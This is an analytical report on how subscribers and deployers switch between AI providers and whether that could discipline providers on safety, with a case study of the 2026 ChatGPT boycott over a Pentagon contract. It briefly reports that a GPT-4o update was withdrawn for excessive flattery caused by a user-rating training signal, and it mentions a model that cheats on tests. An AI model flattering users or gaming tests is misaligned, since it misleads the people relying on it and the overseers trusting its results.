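Einav and colleagues estimated two models of this behaviour, one in which subscribers are inattentive in most months and one in which they notice the charge but find cancelling too much effort. According to the published version of their paper, *Selling Subscriptions*, these obstacles roughly double, on average, what companies earn from a given initial group of subscribers.

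Customers who rarely think about their subscriptions could make cancelling a weaker punishment. Suppose someone loses interest in a $20-a-month chatbot but has only a one-in-five chance of thinking about the subscription in any month. They will make four more payments on average, or $80, before cancelling. If a safety scandal was the reason customers lost interest, their cancellations would be spread over many months, and some would come only when a card expired. Managers would then have trouble connecting the loss with the scandal.

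The research did not cover AI subscriptions, so nobody knows how many AI subscribers have forgotten theirs. In the search engine experiments, about a third of users never reconsidered their choice, which suggests that inattention is common even with tools people use every day. Inattention also complicates the comparison with Netflix and Spotify, because their higher retention may mean that people like them more than chatbots, or only that more people have stopped noticing the charge.

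### Which models deployers buy

Deployers usually pay by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes usage data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. The leading models and their developers changed frequently. More firms had started using several models, but most still concentrated their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues think firms were experimenting with alternatives rather than adopting several models for the long term.

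Later data from OpenRouter show the same pattern. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month of data. In the median application, one model handled all the tokens. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so companies that contract directly with one provider probably switch even less.

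The top-ranked model could change often even if few deployers switched, because the market was growing fast enough for new customers to change the ranking. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later. Even if every early customer had kept using the same model as much as before, the newer usage would have determined which model led.

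Price gives deployers a strong reason to switch from closed models to open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The main products of the leading US companies are closed. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. Taboga cites research on OpenRouter showing that closed models still handled about 80% of tokens from May to September 2025, although open models reached about 90% of their performance.

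Taboga writes that the closed models cost "around six times as much" as the open ones, but the prices in the same sentence are $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a ratio of about eight. Demirer and colleagues found a 90% discount for open models, which implies a ratio of ten, but they compared models of the same intelligence, so the ratios needn't match exactly.

The price per token also exaggerates the saving when a cheaper model uses more tokens. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which cost 40% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for each token it read and 50% less for each token it wrote. But it used more tokens, so running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less.

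Taboga argues that deployers pay the remaining premium for reliability, for integration with their other software, and to avoid the cost of switching providers. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability. Some deployers already pay for this form of safety, but it mainly protects them. A provider could offer these terms and still supply a model that harms other people.

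A large enough saving can overcome these obstacles. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Anthropic, which makes Claude, got the highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index and DeepSeek got a lower one, so the switch took business away from the company with the better safety grade. Customers would have to move in the other direction to discipline providers on safety.

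### Losing share without losing customers

*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had less than half of the chatbot market. The table compares this with other measures of market share, which give very different results.

| Date | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenRouter tokens handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 64% | Taboga |
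| January 2026 | The same | 62% | Taboga |
| April 2026 | US consumers paying for AI who paid OpenAI | About 83% | Calculated from Egan and colleagues |
| End of May 2026 | ChatGPT's part of the assistant market | 46.4% | Pearl |
| June 2026 | US assistant users who had used ChatGPT in the past month | 85.7% | Zou |
| July 2026 | OpenRouter tokens handled by the same four companies' closed models | 23% | Taboga |

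ChatGPT had less than half of the market by one measure while more than four in five paying US consumers still paid OpenAI. It had over a billion monthly users when Hale wrote. A chatbot's market share can fall even if no users leave. If it grows from 600 million users to 960 million while the market doubles from 1 billion to 2 billion, its share drops from 60% to 48%.

On OpenRouter, the four US companies' share also fell, from 62% to 23% in six months, but their closed models handled nearly three times as many tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that the concentration of spending among the companies that create the models rose by 72% between January 2024 and April 2026. Deployers sent a growing volume of work to cheap models but spent relatively little on it. A leading provider could therefore lose a large share of usage with little effect on its revenue.

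Claude gained paying customers during 2026, though sources disagree on the rate of growth. Faisal reports that the share of consumers in the card study who paid Anthropic tripled between January and April. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports growth of about 75% from January to June, based on another company's card data for 28 million people. Growth percentages are unstable when the starting number is small. The New Consumer (2026) found in a third set of card data that Claude's customers spend much more per person than ChatGPT's. A count of customers therefore understates how much money has moved to Claude.

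Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that Google's Gemini was still gaining ground in December. Google had spent part of the year connecting it to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. None of these shifts is evidence that users were looking for a safer company.

### Why they left

Card records show that a customer stopped paying, but not why. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 followed the release of its Claude 4.6 models, and the boycott of OpenAI began in the same period. Some new subscribers probably wanted a better model, some objected to OpenAI's military contract, and others had both reasons. Monthly totals can't separate these groups, and customers who left for a better model were not punishing OpenAI for being unsafe.

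Daily cancellation data could help researchers tell whether customers leave a provider over safety. They would need a safety failure that became public when no company was releasing a model or changing its prices, and could then compare cancellations at the provider involved with those at its rivals. The comparison would measure only how customers reacted, not whether the provider became more careful.

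The card study suggests that customers could apply strong pressure if they knew and cared about a safety problem. Suppose a scandal made a $20 subscription worth $1 a month less to every subscriber. That should have the same effect as a $1 price rise, so with an elasticity of −4.6 the provider would lose about a fifth of its subscribers. People in Zou's survey valued some privacy protections at several times that $1.

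But the same sensitivity would also benefit a rival whose model was worth $1 more because it was faster or more capable. In the earlier decision rule, d is the share of customers a provider loses if safety work delays its next model. The rise in switching around releases is evidence that providers do lose customers this way. There is no comparable measurement of x, the share who would leave after a safety failure.

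## How data, integrations and ecosystems hold AI customers

Individual subscribers leave AI providers fairly often, while many deployers send nearly all their work to one model, partly because deployers may have more to move or replace. Subscribers have a chat history, facts the chatbot has saved about them and a few habits. A company may also have prompts, tests, permissions, trained staff and a contract with two years left.

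### Chat history and memory

A chatbot's provider stores information about each user outside the model and adds relevant parts to later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this information can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A rival's chatbot starts with none of it. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls saved context the main challenge in switching, because Claude itself is easy to learn.

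Rivals gain from lowering this barrier, and several have built import tools. Google released one in March 2026. In the company's announcement, *Make the switch*, Sanglaji wrote that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Google advertised the tool again in November in *ICYMI* (2026).

To move memories to a new chatbot, the user copies a prompt from the new provider, pastes it into the old chatbot and brings back the answer. With the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user asks the old chatbot to list every stored memory, word for word where possible, and then to confirm that the list is complete. The memories that transfer therefore depend on the old model's answer, which is hard to check.

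Customers can move their chat histories as files. The table lists the main terms for three tools, taken from Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

| Tool | What it moves | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT export | Chat history and other account data | Can take seven days, and the download link lasts 24 hours; not in the settings of Business or Enterprise workspaces |
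| Gemini import | Memories as text, and chat files of up to 5 GB each | Personal accounts of adults only |
| Claude import | Memories as text | Experimental; Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work |

An export loses a lot even when the customer stays with the same company. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says that people who upload their history to a second ChatGPT account can only refer to it within a new conversation. The separate chats don't reappear, and memories, files, settings and customised versions of ChatGPT don't transfer. Gemini users, by contrast, can open their imported chats and continue them. But Android Authority notes that Google's tool doesn't connect directly to other chatbots, so users have to move the files manually. At universities using ChatGPT Edu, an administrator decides whether members can export anything, according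 to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*.

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that safety rankings are of little use to people who can't act on them. It also points out that moving all of one's data carries risks. A complete archive on a phone could endanger an activist at a checkpoint, and the new provider's terms apply to whatever the user brings. According to Google's help page, imported chats help train its models, so someone who leaves a provider over privacy could give the next one years of conversations to train on. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations so users can remove them before moving their data. It runs on the user's own device but requires installing the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

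No one knows how many customers stay because of memory. *The Memory Wars* proposes measuring the productivity people lose when they switch, or the time a new assistant takes to become as useful as the old one, but it reports no measurements of either. More than half of OpenAI's new subscribers leave within a year, so memory can't be an overwhelming obstacle to leaving for newcomers. People who have stayed longer leave at a lower rate. Memory may matter more for them, but the rate would also fall if the least satisfied customers had left first.

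Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that stored history can also give a company an advantage in disputes. A company that keeps every conversation can cite those records in a dispute over a refused loan, for example, while the customer has forgotten most of what was said. This argument is also theoretical, but it gives customers a reason to export their history even if they plan to stay.

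Common formats would make switching providers easier. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on portability, describes its specification for exported conversations in *AI & Data Portability*. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), in *Memory Belongs to the User*, propose an open format for memories, which providers now store in incompatible ways. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, suggest that users could keep their memories in their own hub and let each assistant connect to it. They regard incentives as the main obstacle. A provider wins customers by making imports easy but gains nothing from making exports complete, and an import can't restore what an export leaves out. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) welcomes new tools but warns that online services may go back to using people's data to trap them.

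### The price of moving a long conversation

Deployers that pay by the token appear to face an enormous penalty for moving long conversations to another provider. A model has to reread the whole conversation before each reply. To save work, providers temporarily store the calculations for text the model has already read in a cache, and charge much less for that text the next time. A new provider has no cache of the conversation, so it charges full price for its first reading.

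Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*. They sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them in its cache and to a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that didn't. They tested histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, with 20 rounds at each length. They put a unique marker in every sentence so that Qwen couldn't reuse text from an earlier round.

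The first request to Qwen cost 1,225% more than a cached request to DeepSeek for the shortest history and 2,529% more for the longest. But DeepSeek would also have charged far more without its cache. The table sets DeepSeek's cached price at 1 for each length and calculates the other prices from the reported percentages.

| Length of history (tokens) | DeepSeek with a cache | Qwen without a cache | DeepSeek without a cache |
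|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 25 | 45 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

When neither provider has a cache, Qwen is 44% to 47% cheaper than DeepSeek. The apparent premium for switching therefore reflects the loss of the old provider's cache, not a charge for switching. A customer who stayed with DeepSeek but came back after the cache had expired would lose the same discount.

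Rereading a conversation after a switch also costs little. Qwen divides text into tokens differently, so the 100,000-token history became about 138,000 tokens. At Qwen's listed price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, reading them cost about one and a half US cents. A deployer with a million open conversations of that length would pay roughly $15,500 once, after which Qwen would have its own cache. With a model priced at $5 per million tokens, the bill would be about $690,000, but the deployer could avoid most of that by finishing open conversations with the old provider and starting new ones with the new provider.

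Speed was a more serious drawback in this experiment. With the longest history, Qwen took 71 seconds to begin its first answer, or 41 seconds with a cache, while DeepSeek took four seconds without a cache. The delay reflects a difference in quality between the two services, and a customer moving from Qwen to DeepSeek would have waited less.

Lu and colleagues propose that providers discount history brought from another provider, based on how old the history is. No provider offers such a discount, and Lu and colleagues' own comparison gives little reason to require one, since switching added no charge beyond what a customer without a cache would pay.

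### Whether usage data improve models

Some direct evidence supports the data feedback loop described earlier, in which use improves a provider's models for everyone. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, reported in September 2025 that it had retrained a model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

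Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to reject. That is a real improvement, but it is a lead that rivals could overcome. It also came from a narrow task where each decision gives a clear signal, whereas most chatbot conversations end without any sign of whether the answer was right.

Usage data can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. More users would have supplied more of the same ratings.

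The market is evidence against a strong feedback loop in which more users lead to better models. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude for years, yet Anthropic's models have stayed close to OpenAI's or overtaken them. Many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, whose work may yield better data per person. Even so, a customer considering leaving OpenAI has little reason to fear that Anthropic's models must be worse because it has fewer users.

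### Renaming a model and rewriting an application

An application uses a provider's model by sending it text through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. If two providers accept requests in the same format, a developer can switch between them by changing the model name in each request, the address it is sent to and the access key. If the formats differ, the developer has to rewrite part of the application.

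Providers regularly force developers to make such changes by shutting down old models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used GitHub records from 2024 to 2026 to study how developers responded. Kim collected 22,555 code changes and matched 5,139 of them to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found that only 62% were moves away from a retired model, so Kim adjusted the main estimates.

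When a provider retired a model, few developers switched providers, even though they had to edit their code anyway. Among the changes that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider, around 70% stayed with the company that had retired the model, and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest, at 7% in both groups. Anthropic often gave only about 60 days' notice, and developers made 89% of the changes away from its retired models after the shutdown date.

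The work involved depended on how the application used the model. The table gives the median change of each kind.

| Type of application | Share of changes | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Uses agents or outside tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents before answering | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples. The result works only with the original model, so a developer has to repeat the training on any replacement. The table probably understates the effort of changing provider, since most of these developers stayed with the same one. It may also overstate the effort of dealing with a retirement, because developers often save unrelated work in the same change. The figure for fine-tuned models is based on only 62 cases.

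OpenAI's Assistants API was an interface rather than a model, so replacing it meant rewriting the parts of an application that used it, not just changing a model name. OpenAI gave a year's notice, and Kim reports that only 13% of the changes came after the shutdown. That figure is too low, because the data end in September 2026, about a month after the shutdown, and in the full sample only 27% of late changes arrived within a month. If the same holds here, the true share of late changes is nearer 36%. Developers would still have done far better than they did when Anthropic gave short notice, which suggests that they can manage a rewrite if they have time to plan.

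In theory, developers can avoid rewriting code by sending requests through a router, a program that translates them into each provider's format. Narayanan and Kapur write that such tools largely eliminate the friction of changing APIs. But only 3% of the applications in Kim's study already had a router, or 7% in the sample checked by hand. Kim concludes that a router makes the change smaller, yet the median change in the paper added 20 lines in applications that had a router and 8 in those that didn't. Applications with routers are probably larger, so this comparison can't show how much rewriting a router avoids.

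Switching models also takes more than changing code. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and Kim cites research in which accuracy fell substantially when developers moved prompts without revising them. Overall scores can hide new errors. If two models each answer 90 of a deployer's 100 test questions correctly but miss entirely different ones, the score stays at 90 after a switch despite ten new errors, one of which might be about drug doses.

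Only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's study mentioned a set of tests. A deployer without tests can switch quickly, but it can't tell whether the new model is safer in its own product. Some deployers didn't notice that the old model had been retired. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because of the retired model's error message.

These were all public projects, and many had few users or none. Companies with paying customers probably watch their products more closely, and they have more to test before they can switch.

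### Connecting models to tools and permissions

AI agents need access to other software, such as a calendar or a customer database. Without a common standard, each agent needs a separate connection to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, removes most of this duplication. The owner of a tool builds one MCP server, a program that lists what the tool can do and carries out requests. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use it. With MCP, connecting five agents to 20 tools takes five clients (one per agent) and 20 servers, instead of 100 connections.

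A deployer that has built MCP servers for one provider's agent can keep them when it switches to another's. OpenAI explains how developers can submit plugins they built for Anthropic's Claude Code.

The protocol covers the connection, but much of a customer's setup falls outside it. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*, its coding agent, Codex, can import instructions, settings, saved skills, tool connections and the last 30 days of sessions from a rival agent. But OpenAI tells users to review permissions, custom authentication and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points, for example to check a command before an agent runs it.

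Moving to a safer provider could backfire if the new agent handles permissions differently. Suppose a company's old agent could read customer records but had to ask before deleting any. The new agent might delete records without asking, even though its model cheats less in tests. Some permission rules can be moved automatically. Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents* describes how Hermes, its open-source agent, copies Claude Code's lists of allowed and forbidden commands into its own settings. Someone still has to check that the copied rules have the same effect, and a cautious company may ask its security team to approve each one again.

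### Providers that move into applications

Narayanan and Kapur expect these ties to grow as providers sell more than access to a model. They note that railways and telecoms ended up with thin margins, while business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because it is hard for customers to replace. AI providers therefore have a strong reason to move from models into products that hold a company's documents, procedures and history.

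They give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and works more like a member of staff than a tool. An AI worker that serves every team in a company would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down. Unless the provider made that knowledge portable, they argue, the company would have an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". Human employees would also get used to how one provider's agents work and might lose the ability to do the work unaided.

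This is a forecast, and their essay includes evidence against it. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to create a strong marketplace, and Claude's plugins are too thin to keep many customers. Much of the data that would tie a company to an AI provider is in older business systems from firms such as Salesforce and SAP, which sell their own AI products. In 2025 Salesforce restricted how outside companies could copy and index messages from Slack, its workplace chat service. That makes it harder for an AI provider to hold customers through their data, but it also favours whatever assistant the software company offers.

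Providers can also cut off deployers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding application Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Such episodes give deployers a reason to keep a second provider ready, which would also help them leave a provider over safety concerns.

### Defaults, bundles and cloud contracts

Many people get an assistant without choosing one. Google has paid Samsung since January 2025 to install Gemini on its phones, according to testimony in the US competition case over search. That September, the judge barred Google from making such deals exclusive but let it keep paying for placement. Apple announced in January 2026 that Google's models would support a new version of Siri, so iPhone owners may depend on Google's models without ever opening Gemini.

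Defaults may be weaker for AI assistants than for search, where the experiments described earlier show how powerful they can be. In Zou's survey, about three times as many people had used Gemini in the past month as made it their main assistant, and Google had the lowest retention in the card data. Google's phones, browser and office software seem better at getting people to try Gemini than at making them rely on it.

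Bundling adds a financial reason to stay. When an assistant comes with software that a company already buys, as Copilot does with some versions of Microsoft 365 and Gemini with Google Workspace, it appears to cost nothing extra. A safer rival that charges $20 a month per employee then has to justify its full price, which is $1.2 million a year for an organisation with 5,000 employees.

Customers may also find it hard to refuse AI that is bundled with other software. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions and raised the US price by $3 a month. Australia's competition authority sued in October, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million people there by failing to mention a cheaper plan without Copilot. Subscribers could find that plan only by starting to cancel.

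Companies that own a popular platform can also keep rivals off it. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026, while keeping its own. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened an investigation. Elon Musk's xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, arguing that ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone's software shut out other chatbots. Such exclusions remove the most convenient way to reach a rival's chatbot, though people can still open the rival's app.

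Cloud contracts make switching more expensive for larger deployers. A company often commits to spending a set amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount. Suppose it has $1 million of that commitment left and expects to use only $600,000. Buying a $300,000 model through the same cloud would add nothing to its total bill, because the money is already committed, while a safer $200,000 model from outside would add its full price.

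The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. But customers can often change AI models without changing clouds. Claude, for example, has been available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025. Cloud contracts therefore make it hardest to switch to a safer model when the customer's current cloud doesn't offer it.

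### Whether AI agents will do the moving

AI agents could weaken several of these ties by doing the work of moving. They can already rewrite code, convert settings and revise prompts. Import tools have also improved quickly. According to *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026), Codex could at first import settings, skills and session history only from Claude Code. By July 2026 it could also import from Cursor, and it kept project memories that earlier versions had lost. In Kim's study, 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author.

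Those developers still usually made the change late, however, even though it took less work. An estimated 82% of genuine changes came after the model had shut down, with a median delay of 39 days across the matched changes. An agent can replace a model's name in seconds, but only after somebody has noticed the problem and asked it to. Agents likewise won't help inattentive subscribers unless they let an agent watch their accounts and act for them.

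Agents also can't move what the old provider withholds, such as the inner workings of a fine-tuned model, or shorten a contract. As an invented example, suppose a deployer would have to spend $50,000 on adapting its software, $30,000 on tests and approvals, and $40,000 on ending its contract early. An agent that cut the cost of adapting the software by 90% would reduce the total from $120,000 to $75,000. A deployer with a simple application and no contract would save a much larger share.

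Companies may try to keep agents out of their services. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts. Some caution is justified because a criminal could send an agent to collect somebody's chat history. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) recommends that services use open protocols and check each other's security before they transfer data directly. A provider could use these security checks as an excuse for delay, and customers would struggle to tell whether the delay was necessary.

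The outcome may depend on who supplies the agent, because the new provider has a reason to complete the move and the old one doesn't. Competition for customers should therefore keep improving import tools, but better tools will help with every kind of switch, including moves to a cheaper provider with weaker safeguards.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest portability rules, but none was written specifically for chatbots. The table summarises how three of them apply to AI services.

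| Rule | Who benefits | What it requires | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 20 | Individuals | A copy of the personal data they provided, in a form that computers can read | May not cover memories that the chatbot inferred |
| Data Act | Customers of cloud services | Help with switching, and export of the customer's data | Allows penalties for ending a contract early |
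| Digital Markets Act | Users and rivals of designated platforms | Portable data, changeable defaults and access to some features | AI models are not a category of their own |

Article 20 applies when a company processes personal data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The company normally has a month to respond to a request, so a seven-day wait for a ChatGPT export is within the limit. People can also ask the company to send their data directly to another company, but only "where technically feasible". European data protection authorities interpret the right as covering records of what a person did, but not conclusions the company drew from them. A user's own messages are therefore covered, but a profile inferred from them may not be, even though it could be the part most useful to a new assistant. Businesses can't use Article 20 for company data.

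The law hasn't guaranteed European users the best import tools. Article 20 of the GDPR obliges the old provider to hand over a user's data, but it doesn't oblige the new provider to build a tool that can read the data. In spring 2026, Google's import page excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later announced the import tool for UK users.

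The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and does more for deployers. It covers computing services that customers use on demand over the internet, which probably includes most hosted AI models and assistants. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers must stop charging for switching, including for taking data out, by 12 January 2027. They can still withhold material that would reveal their trade secrets, and that material might include a fine-tuned model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules for many custom-made services under older contracts.

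The Digital Markets Act applies to large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. It lists ten kinds of service, including operating systems, search engines, messaging services and virtual assistants. Google's duties for Android can therefore affect how Gemini competes on phones. In January 2026, the Commission began to specify how Google should give rival assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses. A chatbot used on a website falls under the Act only if the Commission designates it within one of the ten categories.

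These rules can make leaving easier, but deployers still have to test a new model and retrain staff, which are two of the larger burdens of switching.

### Which ties hold which customers

No study has measured all these ties on one scale, so the ranking in the table is a judgement. Obstacles rank higher if the customer can't remove them alone, and lower if a few hours' work or an agent could overcome them. The table leaves out cached conversations because losing them is usually a small, one-time cost.

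| Customer | Strongest tie | Second | Third | What would loosen the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot user | Default or bundled assistant | Memory and chat history | Familiarity | Trying a rival |
| Paying consumer | Memory and chat history | Bundles with other subscriptions | Automatic renewal | Complete exports that a rival can read |
| Employee or student with an organisation's account | The organisation's choice of provider | History they may be unable to export | Work routines | A decision by the organisation |
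| Deployer that only sends prompts | Revising and testing prompts | Unused cloud commitments | Changing the code | A ready set of tests |
| Deployer with agents or fine-tuned models | Rebuilding and testing them | Permissions and security approval | Contract terms | Open standards and spare capacity with a second provider |
| Large organisation with an assistant in its office software | Bundle and multi-year contract | Permissions and company data | Staff routines | Portability terms agreed before signing |

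## Case reports: the 2026 ChatGPT boycott and other episodes

The 2026 ChatGPT boycott is the clearest case so far of customers leaving an AI provider over its conduct. Within three days, OpenAI announced changes to the contract they objected to, but others were also pressing for those changes. In several other episodes, a provider's product did more direct harm, yet there is little sign that customers left.

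### How the boycott began

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a follow-up deal for classified networks.

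Anthropic accepted most military uses of its models. On 26 February, its chief executive refused to allow two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to surveillance because the law permits too much of it. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met his objection. He objected to autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable to control them.

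President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the next day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's stand earlier that day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that Trump announced air strikes on Iran less than a day after Altman announced the deal. Some of the anger at OpenAI that weekend may have been about the war.

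OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defended the deal on 28 February. The company said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved.

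The contract language in the same post was weaker than these promises. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or policy already required human control. It prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Location records that a data broker sells to anyone might not count as private, the gap Amodei had described two days earlier.

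### The first week

The table shows how US app users responded, using Sensor Tower estimates from Lee.

| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average from 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% | The previous 30 days |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 775% | The day before |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | Down 13% | The day before |
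| ChatGPT daily users, 28 February | Down 13% | The day before |
| Claude downloads, 27 February | Up 37% | The day before |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% | The day before |

Lee gives percentages but no counts of uninstalls, so the number of people who left is unknown. If 0.1% of users delete the app on an ordinary day, four days at three times that rate would remove 1.2% of users instead of 0.4%.

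Part of the drop in daily users was probably normal, because 28 February was a Saturday and many people use ChatGPT for work or school. Lee also reports that visits to ChatGPT's website on 1 March were 17% lower than a week earlier, but the comparison is between a Sunday and a Monday. Daily app users were only 2% below the previous week.

Claude's downloads jumped on 27 February, before most people could have heard of OpenAI's deal, so the first new users were probably supporting Anthropic or curious about it rather than punishing OpenAI. Claude topped Apple's US app chart on 28 February and overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on 2 March.

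A campaign called QuitGPT organised much of the protest. It had been asking people to cancel ChatGPT since before the Pentagon dispute, and political donations were one of its complaints. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that people leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump. Some of these people might have left even if OpenAI had refused the Pentagon's terms.

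The campaign's count of supporters rose from 1.5 million, reported in Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, to more than 2.5 million a few days later. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this total included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, so someone who reposted a message and kept using ChatGPT would count as much as someone who left. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

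### What OpenAI changed, and whether it signed

On 2 March OpenAI added new contract language to its post, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban covers personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the service without a new agreement.

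The new wording addresses the gap in the old one, at least on paper. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement on surveillance but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" is also open to dispute, because an agency that monitors foreigners may collect Americans' messages in the process and say it did not mean to.

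It is still unclear whether this language is in the contract. Axios' *Scoop* reported in early March that the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it. The contract document The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, three days before OpenAI announced the change, and the government blacked out the document's entire section on "System Oversight".

In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement". The statement listed the three limits OpenAI had announced on 28 February but did not mention purchased data or the NSA. The company and the Pentagon may well have signed the March wording, but neither has published a contract containing it.

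Another clause shows how hard it is for customers to check such claims. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed it was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said it had rejected the clause and that the document was an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the document marked it as a draft. OpenAI did not provide the full contract, which could have settled the matter.

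### Why OpenAI changed its terms

OpenAI employees were among the critics. Townhall (2026) reports that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, and Nolan describes a letter supporting Anthropic that many OpenAI employees signed. One OpenAI research scientist wrote publicly that the deal was not "worth it". Another, Noam Brown, wrote on social media that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported.

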